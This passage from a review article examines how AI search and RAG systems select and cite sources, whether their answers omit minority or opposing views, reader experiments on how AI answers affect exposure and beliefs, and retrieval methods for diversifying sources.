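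In this example, the 166 famous sites that the AI service leaves out are at a disadvantage. Something similar may happen in practice. Grossman and colleagues found that the AI systems favored less popular sites, and that this most disadvantaged sites ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th, which have plenty of visitors but aren't household names.

### Blocked publishers, in-house sites and forums

Some of the shift away from popular sites comes from publishers' own choices. Grossman and colleagues list 21 well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, although ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All of them block Google-Extended, a crawler setting that lets a site keep its content out of Gemini. AI Overviews can still use sites that block it, but cited them less often than ordinary search did, and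 the researchers could not say why. Popular sites were still at a disadvantage after the analysis controlled for blocking, so blocking doesn't explain the whole shift.

Who owns a site also seems to affect how often AI search cites it. AI Overviews cited google.com and YouTube, which Google owns, more often than ordinary search did. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) describes a stronger pattern on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Baidu's AI summaries drew on fewer sites than Google's Chinese-language summaries did, and the most visible of those sites were mainly parts of Baidu.

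For minority views, the type of site may matter more than its popularity. A hotel guest who couldn't sleep is more likely to complain on a forum than in a magazine. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, for 300 consumer-electronics queries, social or community sites made up 34% of the sources in ordinary Google results, 8% for GPT-4o and 1% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both models relied more on independent media and review sites. Google's AI products may be different. In one marketing firm's data, Pagadala found that video and community sites typically received 21% of citations in AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, but between 0.6% and 9.2% on ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. An opinion that appears only in forum posts would therefore be easier to find through some services than others.

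### Political lean

Yang rated news outlets by who shares their links on Twitter, using a panel of more than 1.5 million users matched to US voter records. Scores run from −1 for outlets shared mostly by Democrats to +1 for those shared mostly by Republicans. Yang classed outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above +0.33 as right-leaning. OpenAI's models gave 14.5% of their news citations to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to right-leaning ones. The shares were 23.6% and 1.2% for Perplexity's models, and 26.3% and 0.8% for Google's.

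Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The imbalance between left and right is very large, but most of the citations went to outlets classed as centrist, which include CNN and the *New York Times*. Classing those two as left-leaning would make the lean larger. The imbalance remained after Yang accounted for the topic and purpose of the questions. The audit has no benchmark, such as the share of relevant articles that right-leaning outlets published, so it can't show whether AI search passed over suitable right-leaning articles or found few to choose from.

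Aral and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that AI Overviews cite fewer left-leaning and more right-leaning and centrist sources. But they compared AI Overviews with ordinary Google results, which earlier audits had found to lean left, so AI search could still lean left, only less than the results it replaces. Consistent with this, Yang describes a study by Jaidka and Furniturewala in which an AI search tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News over more than 80,000 queries. Aral and colleagues had political ratings for only about a fifth of the sites, so their result is weak evidence about the rest.

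The political lean of cited sources does not seem to affect which answers users of AI search prefer. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose a winner. Neither the lean nor the quality of the cited outlets predicted the choice, but longer answers tended to win. Most questions on the platform weren't political, and users may not have looked at the citations. Still, tuning a service on such votes would not make its citations more politically balanced.

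### Well-known and little-known brands

A topic's popularity can affect an answer separately from the popularity of its sources. Chen and colleagues tested this with 108 questions comparing two famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, and 108 comparing two specialised ones, such as the coffee makers Aeropress and Chemex. The AI systems drew on a narrower set of sites for the specialised brands. The share of cited domains that were unique was 68.6%, compared with 74.2% for the famous brands, and for three of the four systems the overlap with Google's top ten was 3 to 4 percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that only a few review sites and discussion threads cover specialised products. Answers about a little-known product would then depend more on the opinions of a handful of reviewers.

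Chen and colleagues also tested how much GPT-4o relied on web pages when it ranked products and services. They gave it excerpts from a search and asked for a ranking, then swapped the names of two ranked items throughout the excerpts and asked again. Items moved by an average of 2.6 places in well-known categories such as family cars and 4.6 places in obscure ones such as family law firms in Toronto. They conclude that the model relies on memory for famous names and on the documents for obscure ones.

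Their own control weakens that conclusion. Just shuffling the excerpts moved items by 2.3 and 4.2 places, so most of the movement after a swap may be ordinary instability. The test does show that rankings of obscure items are less stable, so chance differences in retrieval order affect them more.

A related result is better evidence that the model uses its parametric knowledge. In rankings of popular products, 16% of the names appeared in none of the retrieved excerpts. When GPT-4o named Toyota in car rankings, the brand was missing from the excerpts only 6% of the time, compared with 73% for Infiniti. In these cases parametric knowledge added brands that retrieval had left out, but readers could not trace those recommendations to a source.

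### Retrieval and the range of claims

Citing many sites doesn't guarantee that an answer contains many different claims. Wright and colleagues ran the largest test of this, using their diversity measure, which gives the effective number of different claims in a set of texts. They tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT) on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as democracy or nuclear weapons, and the other 125 were historical events and public figures from 12 countries. For each topic, the models responded to 200 requests of the kind people make, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. The 1.7 million responses contained 70 million claims.

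Each model answered once from memory and once with passages from the top 20 Google results for the topic. For comparison, the researchers extracted claims from the top 40 Google results. Models working from memory produced an average of 940 effective claims per topic, and retrieval added about 657, or 70%. The web pages contained about 3,110, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from the best model, GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers had too few pages to capture the full variety of the web.

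Newer models generally gave more diverse claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 improved most. Larger models gave less diverse claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest this is because large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

This is good evidence that retrieval can widen what a language model says, but the size of the effect depends on the test setup. The study used its own RAG system, which shuffled the more relevant passages to give the model varied material. A deployed system that returned the same few passages each time would probably gain less. The comparison with the web also favours the web, since it used 40 web pages while the models could draw on only 20.

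The 2,621 claims about democracy are spread over 200 responses, more than any one person would read on the topic. The figure describes what many users would see collectively, so each person could still get a narrow answer. Wright and colleagues also excluded obscure topics by requiring each topic to have a reasonably developed Wikipedia article.

Tests of single answers give mixed results. Kirsten and colleagues had a language model list the concepts that came up for each query, then counted how many each system covered. Google's first page of results covered 78% on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. For the queries on which the systems agreed least, many of them ambiguous or badly worded, ordinary results covered 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews. For ordinary search, these figures count only the titles and short excerpts on the results page. When the researchers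 included the full text of the pages, ordinary search covered more concepts but also more irrelevant material. Someone who skims the results page may therefore learn about as much as someone who reads the AI answer, and can learn more by opening the pages.

Aral and colleagues measured variety by how far apart the pieces of a result lie in embedding space:

variety = average of [1 − cos(a, b)] over all pairs of pieces a and b

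The pieces were sentences or bullet points for AI Overviews and the excerpts under each link for ordinary search. AI Overviews scored lower in every category of query, and the gap grew when a language model reworded both kinds of text to remove differences in style. But the score is a poor measure of how much viewpoints differ, because consecutive sentences in one explanation are naturally close in subject, and two opposed opinions about the same thing can also be close together.

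### Whose accounts retrieval adds

In the test by Wright and colleagues, retrieval helped most with general topics and those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Across the 13 groups of topics, the gain was larger where the web pages themselves were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, so they may have missed varied local coverage of other countries.

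They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. The models reproduced significantly more of the English article's claims in five countries, and significantly more of the local-language article's claims in none. All the prompts were in English, so some difference is unsurprising. But a view that is common in one country can be rare in English-language sources, and a user who asks in English may never learn of it.

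Asking in another language might not solve the problem. Yang describes a study in which Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot the same questions in five languages before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. In every language, Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from Britain and the United States.

### One-sided answers

A few audits examine the positions presented in the answers instead of the sites cited. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to AI search services and to deep-research tools, which run many searches and write a long report. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral. The study counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

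| System | One-sided answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% |

These rates are high, given that an answer needs only one opposing statement to pass the test. They are also a little hard to believe. GPT-5's deep-research answers averaged 142 statements across all questions, so it would be odd if more than half of its answers to debate questions contained no opposing statement. The labelling may have used a strict definition of an opposing statement.

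The wording of the questions also matters. Many assume one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a list of reasons for that side is a direct answer. When Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 deep research about the same debate from both directions, each answer gave only the side that the question assumed, whether or not it was the more popular one. The retrievers that Chen and Choi tested behaved similarly.

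*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) found that three AI search services gave one-sided answers to 50% to 80% of debate questions. Perplexity had the highest rate even though its answers were the longest, so brevity doesn't explain why opposing views were left out.

Grossman and colleagues used 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. Of the AI Overviews, 33.4% began by answering yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of those Overviews may have given the other side further down. Both products are Google's, so the difference suggests that taking a stance is partly a matter of design.

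Kirsten and colleagues compared single answers from AI systems with a page of ordinary search results, using questions that could be answered yes, no or with a mixture. The AI systems answered yes 55% of the time, no 19% and with a mixture 26%. In ordinary search, the top ten results all had the same label for only 16% of the questions, so readers of a results page can usually see some disagreement. That figure overstates the disagreement, however, because labelling errors can make results that agree appear to differ. If ten results agreed but the labelling model had a 10% chance of mislabelling each one at random, all ten would receive the correct label only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

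When the researchers repeated the questions after five minutes, the AI systems also changed their verdicts on between 9% and 27% of them, depending on the system. This happened even with randomness set to its minimum where the system allowed it. A person who asks only once can't tell from the answer that asking again might produce a different verdict.

### Between the question and the citation

Most audits record only the question and the citations, so they can't show whether the system never searched for a missing source, ranked it too low, or read it and then left it out.

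For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the November 2026 US midterm elections. They collected more than 15,750 answers and recorded what the models searched for, read and cited.

Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and candidates' positions for 6%, while GPT and Gemini mostly looked for positions and rarely for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government sites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Over half of Claude's were to news, and it almost never cited a campaign site. A voter using Claude would therefore learn about a candidate mainly through journalists, while one using GPT would more often get the candidate's own account. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question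 on the same day. The news outlet cited most often also differed: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok.

Some of these differences arose before ranking. If a model never searches for a candidate's positions, a fairer ranking of the results won't add them to the answer. But even this study could not observe the pages that the ranker rejected.

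*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate what a deep-research agent missed. The method predicts which conclusion each available document supports, including those the agent never opened, then corrects the average using the recorded probability that the agent would select each document. On questions from systematic reviews, this came 9.2% closer to the true average of the available documents than averaging what the agent had read. On records from a publicly available agent, the improvement was 60.1%. The method requires the full set of candidate documents and the selection probabilities, which outsiders don't have for commercial services.

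Even with those records, an auditor would have to read the pages to know whether little-known sites bring in minority views, because personal blogs and famous newspapers can both publish either majority or dissenting opinions. None of the audits that measured popularity also labelled the positions taken on the cited pages.

Little-known sites may not always add new viewpoints. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector of machine-written text on 19,154 of the cited pages, and it flagged about 16% as probably written by AI. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figure may be higher, since the detector missed almost a third of the articles in a test set from sites known for machine-written content. Only 2.9% of the flagged pages came from the 25 most-cited sites. The rest were spread across less-cited sites, where a page may simply reword what better-known sites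 have already published.

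## Experiments with readers

Audits record what AI search displays, but people may ignore an answer, read beyond it or already know what it leaves out. Researchers can measure the effect on readers by randomly assigning them different search tools. The largest experiment of this kind found that AI answers widened the range of news topics people received. Smaller laboratory experiments, which tested opinions rather than topics, had more worrying results.

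### AI answers at the *Washington Post*

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that the *Washington Post* ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The newspaper randomly assigned readers to one of two versions of the site's search when they first used the search box. In one version, 26,639 readers got an ordinary ranked list of articles. In the other, 10,922 readers got the same kind of list with an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles. Both versions searched the same archive.

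The researchers used a topic model to sort the archive into 58 news topics. Each article a reader opened counted as one unit of information, divided among its topics. Each AI answer shown on screen also counted as one unit, divided according to the average topic mix of the articles it cited. "Shared information" meant units on the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary-search group.

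Readers with AI answers received 69% more shared information than readers using ordinary search. Their effective number of topics was 5.55, compared with 4.58 for ordinary search. This measure is calculated like the effective number of claims in Wright and colleagues' work. The ten most popular topics made up 36.7% of what readers with AI answers consumed, compared with 40.7% for ordinary search.

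### More in common, and more variety

Common ground and breadth could rise together because readers received more information overall. Information on the common topics rose from 0.68 to 1.14 units per reader, but its share of the total fell from 50% to 46% because information on the other 44 topics rose more, from 0.69 to 1.34.

Suppose two readers each open one article about the election and one about a hobby of their own. If AI answers then give each of them one more item on the election and two on new subjects, they have twice as much election news in common, even though the election's share of their reading has fallen from half to two-fifths.

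Part of the increase came from extra searching. Readers with AI answers made an average of 2.26 searches, compared with 1.75 for those without them. They also followed 22% of their searches directly with another search, compared with 10%.

The average similarity between two readers' topics also rose, from 0.026 to 0.068. Most of this rise occurred because a pair scores zero if either reader consumed nothing that the researchers could measure, and the share of readers who consumed something measurable rose from 60% to 89%. Among pairs in which both readers did so, these figures imply that similarity rose only from about 0.070 to 0.086. Lee and colleagues report that this smaller rise becomes a fall if each article counts towards a single topic.

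### Does a displayed answer count as reading?

The results depend heavily on treating an answer on the screen as something the reader consumed.

| Measure | Ordinary search | AI version, opened articles only | AI version, answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.676 | 0.685 | 1.144 |
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 35.1% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics | 4.58 | 4.61 | 5.55 |
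| Share of the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 38.1% | 36.7% |

AI answers account for 98% of the increase in shared information. Without them, slightly fewer readers encountered a shared topic, and the range of topics per reader hardly changed. The shift away from popular topics depends less on AI answers, since about two-thirds of it remains when only opened articles are counted.

An answer and an article also count equally, although the published totals imply that the average article had about 1,200 words and the average answer fewer than 100. Measured in words, total consumption rose by 14% rather than 82%. If an answer counted as half an article, the increase in shared information would be 35% instead of 69%. People probably read many of the answers, because time on article and search pages rose by 20%, but the records can't show how much they took in.

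The method may also exaggerate breadth. An answer that cites five articles on five different topics counts as covering five topics, even if its text deals with only one. Lee and colleagues checked this by estimating topics from the answers' text. Breadth still rose, but by 4.22 topics rather than 0.97, perhaps because they built their topic model from full articles, and it assigns short texts to too many topics. The increase was 0.32 when they refitted the model with a different random starting point, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

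The table's two rows on breadth and popularity include only readers with at least two articles or answers. These readers made up 30% of the ordinary-search group and, when answers are counted, 61% of the AI group, so the two sets of readers may differ in other ways. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and the newspaper did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers to groups. The groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for those differences changed little.

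It is also unclear why readers opened articles on less popular topics. Their queries leaned slightly towards more popular topics, if anything, and the articles cited in answers covered topics about as popular as those in the ordinary results for the same query. The comparison of articles covered only a minority of searches, so it could have missed a difference.

### Topics on one newspaper's site

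Articles for and against stricter immigration limits both add to the immigration total, so the range of topics doesn't measure the range of opinions. The experiment could have recorded more topics and more common ground even if AI answers gave only the majority's case on every subject. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that summaries may favour particular accounts or hide disagreement.

Readers may also behave differently on the open web. At the *Post*, AI answers raised the number of articles opened per reader by about 5%, and around 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that Google users in a panel study clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one, and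 very rarely clicked the sources an Overview cited. Google may show Overviews for questions that need less reading, so the study can't establish that the Overviews caused these differences. But if they did, a view that appears only in the linked pages would reach fewer people on Google than at the *Post*.

### Questions that favour one's own side

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested selective exposure, the tendency to seek information that agrees with one's existing views. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or the cancellation of student debt, and then write a short essay. Participants used an ordinary search engine, a RAG chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with references. Every tool searched the same 47 documents on the topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were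 neutral.

For each person, the researchers took the percentage of queries that agreed with the person's view and subtracted the percentage that opposed it. The average difference was 1.5 points with ordinary search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot plus references. The gaps between the chatbots and ordinary search are medium to large by the usual standard (0.76 and 0.60 standard deviations). People asked about 3.5 questions each, so these gaps amount to roughly one extra question on the user's own side for every two people.

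These queries barely changed the attitudes people reported in any group, and the essays leaned towards their writers' original views by about 35 points with all three tools. But when participants then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users more strongly favoured the one that matched their views. The gap in agreement between the articles was 1.79 and 1.89 points on a five-point scale for the two chatbots, compared with 0.80 for ordinary search.

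People can also avoid opposing views when they choose which results to click, which the comparison of queries doesn't measure. Those who used ordinary search clicked an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. The search engine also matched words by how they sound, while the chatbots searched by meaning, so some of the difference in queries may come from people learning what each tool could handle.

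In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues made the chatbot lean towards or against the user's opinion by changing both its documents and its instructions. They recruited 148 new people and compared them with the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment.

| Chatbot | Lean of queries towards the user's view | Lean of essays | Change in attitude towards original view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 42.9 points | 51.7 points | 0.27 |
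| Neutral | 15.6 points | 34.8 points | 0.00 |
| Disagreed with the user | 12.3 points | 15.6 points | 0.08 |

A change of 0.27 on a six-point scale is small, and its difference from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one. A system that favours the majority view agrees with most of its users, so they may not notice the minority views it leaves out. The disagreeing chatbot made essays more balanced but hardly changed the questions people asked, so reading opposing views did not lead them to look for more.

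### How a few words can change a belief

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 people in total, on queries that ask for only one side, such as "caffeine health risks". First, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic, and the direction correlated only weakly with people's prior beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When another group chose a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, and only 8% said they had written their query to confirm a belief.

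The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two opposite queries, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs. After using Google, the groups differed in the direction of their assigned queries on all six topics, from 0.29 standard deviations for future crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. To check that the query itself hadn't influenced people, the researchers showed another 251 participants the same balanced results under different search terms. Beliefs did not differ between the search terms.

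A one-sided query can influence readers' beliefs even when the answer mentions both sides. In one study, 774 people read ChatGPT 3.5's response to a one-sided query. The responses acknowledged the opposing view, but beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which side the query favored. In another study, Dutch students who had searched Google for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one 52% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had searched for its risks.

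Experiments that assign opposite queries show how much wording can matter, but most people don't choose such different words. Leung and Urminsky also had 751 people either use their own search terms or search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterward when people used their own terms, and a 0.55-point difference when they used the balanced query. The measured direction of the query mediated only 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or about 7%, so most of the persistence of people's beliefs in that study had other causes.

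### Wording and ranking are separate causes

Tests of one-sided queries have found that a retriever can treat every document fairly and still return mostly complaints to someone who asks for complaints. Removing popularity signals from the ranker would not change that. A carefully worded, neutral query also can't fully correct a ranker that favours one side. In the first study by Leung and Urminsky, between 66% and 91% of search terms were neutral, so the balance of results for those terms would depend on the collection and the ranking.

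The two causes also affect different people. A ranker that favours praise for a hotel affects everyone who asks about it, while one-sided wording mainly affects people who already expect a good or a bad stay.

Asking users to correct for their own wording had limited success. A second search did not weaken the link between people's earlier and later beliefs, but when Leung and Urminsky asked people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite query, the gap in beliefs fell from 1.67 points to 0.87.

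Changing the system helped more. In a study of how age affects mental abilities, 793 people each asked a chatbot their own question. Half received the most relevant answer, and half received one that covered several perspectives within the same word limit. The broader answers produced more positive beliefs about ageing (3.98 compared with 3.40, or about 0.4 standard deviations), and people found them just as useful and relevant. The study doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate. On a question with a settled answer, telling a chatbot to cover several perspectives could create false balance.

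A search service can also broaden the query. Leung and Urminsky found that an early AI version of Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did so inconsistently, and one-sided questions about caffeine still led readers to different beliefs.

### Studies with newer systems

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent test of the result from Sharma and colleagues, found no harm from chatbots. In the experiment, 194 people researched one of four debates, such as whether students should wear uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Afterwards, chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 arguments they had not given before, compared with 2.58 for search users. The quality of reasoning was almost identical in both groups, and about two-thirds of each group kept exactly the same attitude.

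The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so the study could have missed smaller effects. The topics were familiar, so participants had less to learn. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure whether people's questions favoured their own side or how people reacted to new articles, the two measures on which the earlier chatbots did worse. Their study is consistent with the earlier finding that attitudes hardly changed, but it doesn't test the findings about questions and reactions on newer models.

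In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), participants spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google without AI Overviews, and kept a diary. ChatGPT users started with a narrow query in 33% of their diary entries, compared with 4% for Google users. The narrow queries were usually tailored to the person, such as asking how much protein someone of a given weight should eat, rather than slanted towards an opinion.

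One participant complained that ChatGPT "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat". On a test question comparing animal and plant protein, 21% of the ChatGPT group answered correctly, compared with 57% of the Google group. One would expect this if an assistant's default answer suits the majority and users don't ask about alternatives. But only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished the study, so the difference could easily have another explanation.

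The layout of the page may matter more than the choice of model. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), 362 people chose an event in New York using ordinary filters, a RAG chatbot or both. Those with only the chatbot often searched too narrowly or asked for events that weren't in the catalogue. They valued their chosen event at $24.97 on average, compared with $30.44 for people who had both tools. Using GPT-5.4 instead of the much older GPT-4.1 mini made no significant difference. The study was about events, not viewpoints, but the result suggests that a visible list helps people discover options they would not have thought to request.

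A slanted AI summary can influence people even when they also see a list of ordinary search results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people saw a page of search results on one of four issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, while the ordinary results were the same for everyone. The summaries influenced attitudes even when they appeared halfway down the page, especially among people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more.

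### Where the results conflict

The *Post* experiment and the studies of selective exposure mostly measure different things. If a reader used AI search to explore six political issues instead of four, but asked about each one from the same side, the newspaper's data would show greater breadth, while the method of Sharma and colleagues would show selective exposure.

The studies conflict more directly on exploration. Chatbots narrowed people's searches in the studies of nutrition and events, while *Post* readers with AI answers searched more often and received information on more topics. Layout could explain much of the difference, since the *Post* kept the ordinary results below the answer and the other two studies tested chat alone. The conflict is also smaller when only opened articles are counted, because the range of articles each *Post* reader opened stayed the same.

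The laboratory studies also differ on whether one-sided questions change beliefs. Leung and Urminsky found that they did, but Sharma and colleagues found no such effect in their first experiment. A likely reason is that the questions differed more in wording in Leung and Urminsky's experiments, where people received directly opposed queries. Sharma and colleagues' chatbot users asked, on average, only about half a question more on their own side, and the chatbot had instructions to stay neutral.

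None of these experiments removed a minority view from an otherwise identical answer. In the hotel example, researchers could give one group of travellers an answer that mentions the noise and another group the same answer without it, then ask both groups how many guests they think complained and whether they would book a room.

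## Tests of retrieval methods meant to restore minority views

In the study of beliefs about ageing, readers found answers that covered several perspectives as useful as narrower ones. To give such answers regularly, a RAG system needs documents that express different views. Researchers have tried to supply them by reordering search results, running extra searches, adding randomness to the ranking, retraining the embedder and matching the documents to a target mix of opinion. Most of these methods improve the score they were designed to improve, but that score is often only a loose measure of whether a single answer about a hotel gives a traveller what they need.

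### Spreading the results apart

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, penalises a document for resembling those already chosen. The system picks documents one at a time, and each time it takes the candidate d with the highest value of

λ · Sim₁(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(d, d′)

Sim₁ is the document's relevance to the query q. Sim₂ is its similarity to another document, and the maximum runs over the documents d′ already chosen. When λ is 1, this is ordinary relevance ranking. Lower values of λ give more weight to variety.

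Suppose MMR weights relevance and similarity equally (λ = 0.5), and the first review chosen praises the hotel's quiet rooms. A near-copy of that review, with a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95, scores −0.035. A review that praises the breakfast, with a relevance of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.5, scores 0.125 and is chosen instead. MMR therefore deals well with near-copies, which can otherwise fill the top five. But a complaint that the rooms were noisy may use much the same words as the first review. With a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.90, it scores −0.05, which is also below the breakfast review. Agrawal and colleagues object that MMR can penalise a system for retrieving both sides of an argument.

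Chen and Choi applied MMR to the top 100 passages for each question in BERDS, their benchmark of contested questions. They also tried query expansion, in which GPT-4 wrote several possible views on each question without seeing the benchmark's list. The retriever then searched for each one, and the system took the best passages from each search in turn.

| Questions with every view in the top five | Ordinary ranking | With MMR | With query expansion |
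|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Wikipedia, DPR | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.4% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.7% | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Sphere, DPR | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.6% | 33.6% | 33.7% |
| Google results, BM25 | 21.6% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.4% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

MMR raised coverage in four of the eight settings and query expansion in six, but no gain was larger than 3.4 percentage points. In all eight settings, MMR also reduced the share of passages that contained any listed view. Chen and Choi suggest MMR did little because passages with different wording don't always express different views.

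A better retriever helped more than either method. On Sphere, NV-Embed-v2 covered every view for 40% of the questions without any step to increase diversity, while Contriever stayed below 34% with either method. Chen and Choi did not test the methods with NV-Embed-v2 because of the computation required, so it's unclear whether combining them would improve coverage further.

Query expansion was probably easier in this test than it would be in practice. The version of GPT-4 that expanded the queries had also written many of the views on the benchmark's list, so it was likely to predict them. A language model asked about a real hotel could predict that some guests complain of noise, but not that the lift breaks down every weekend.

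### Searching for one viewpoint at a time

The system in *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) looks for viewpoints one by one, whereas query expansion requires guessing them all at the start. It first answers the question with ordinary RAG and lists the viewpoints in that answer. A language model then names a viewpoint missing from the list, writes a query for it and searches the web. A version of MMR reranks the results, penalizing pages that resemble those from earlier rounds or those already chosen in the current one. The model writes an answer from the new viewpoint, revises it to fit the original question and starts another round.

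Hu and colleagues tested DIVERGE with four language models, including GPT-5.1. They used 100 open-ended questions from each of two datasets, one on political and social issues, and had each system answer every question ten times. DIVERGE roughly doubled the variety of the answers compared with the same model without retrieval, measured both by the distance between the answers' embeddings and by the share of their claims that didn't overlap. Quality, as rated by a language model, fell by less than 2% on average.

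Ordinary RAG generally gave less varied answers than no retrieval, and varying the documents did little to help. A model can receive a wide range of documents and still pick out the same points every time. On the political questions, GPT-5 mini scored 0.35 without retrieval and 0.22 with ordinary RAG, on a measure that combines quality with the variety of claims. Adding MMR, shuffled documents and several rewordings of the query raised the RAG score only to 0.34, while DIVERGE reached 0.72.

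This result seems to contradict Wright and colleagues, who found that retrieval widened the range of claims. The results probably differ because they varied their requests and shuffled the passages, whereas ten runs of a single question would mostly give the model the same passages.

DIVERGE spreads its variety over ten answers, each written from one viewpoint. Someone who reads only one answer could get a narrower view than without it, so the method suits a service that shows several answers side by side or merges them. DIVERGE also has the language model list the viewpoints before looking for evidence, and doesn't estimate how many people hold them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may still underrepresent minority perspectives. Of the 30 low-quality answers they examined, 40% had drifted from what the user wanted and 30% gave overly generic advice.

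### Giving lower-ranked documents a turn

Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, fill the list by lottery, so that the sixth-ranked review sometimes reaches the language model. The chance that document d takes the next place is

P(d) = exp(s(d)^α) / Σ exp(s(d′)^α)

where s is the retriever's score, rescaled to lie between 1 and 2, and the sum runs over the documents not yet drawn. The parameter α controls how much chance matters. If the best review scores 2 and another scores 1.9, the best is 1.1 times as likely to come next when α is 1, and about 19 times as likely when α is 4.

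Kim and Diaz call a ranking fair if equally useful documents get equal exposure over many requests. They count a document as useful if adding it alone improves the language model's output. They tested 12 combinations of retriever and language model on seven tasks that draw on a user's own history. When they slightly randomized the ranking, output quality matched or beat that of the fixed ranking for all 12 systems on a writing task and for 8 of the 12 on a classification task, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. Nearly random rankings lowered quality for every system on both tasks. Fairer retrieval generally led the models to use the sources more evenly in their answers.

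These tasks were easy for random retrieval, because 31% of the documents in the writing task were useful. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026) report a larger loss in performance in *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG*. Their system used the records of similar patients to help identify a hospital patient's main procedure from four options. It was right 80% of the time without retrieval and 92% with the top five records. With five records from the most random lottery, accuracy fell to about 79%, so retrieval no longer helped. The lottery did bring each demographic group's exposure closer to its share of the records. But under the fixed ranking, accuracy had differed between groups by only about one percentage point, so there was little unfairness in the results to correct.

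If all 1,000 hotel reviews had the same score, a lottery would give each traveller about a 92% chance of an answer based on at least one complaint. But if the retriever scores complaints lower, the lottery keeps most of that bias. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) shows this with Wikipedia biographies, half of them of women. GPT-4o mini used five biographies to answer each query about influential people or role models in a field. The paper compares a fixed ranking and a lottery with two methods that use gender labels. "Forced exposure" fills about half of the places from each gender, taking the highest-scoring biographies first. The corrected lottery changes the odds after each draw to bring women's exposure to 50%.

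| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of sources cited | People correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Lottery | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
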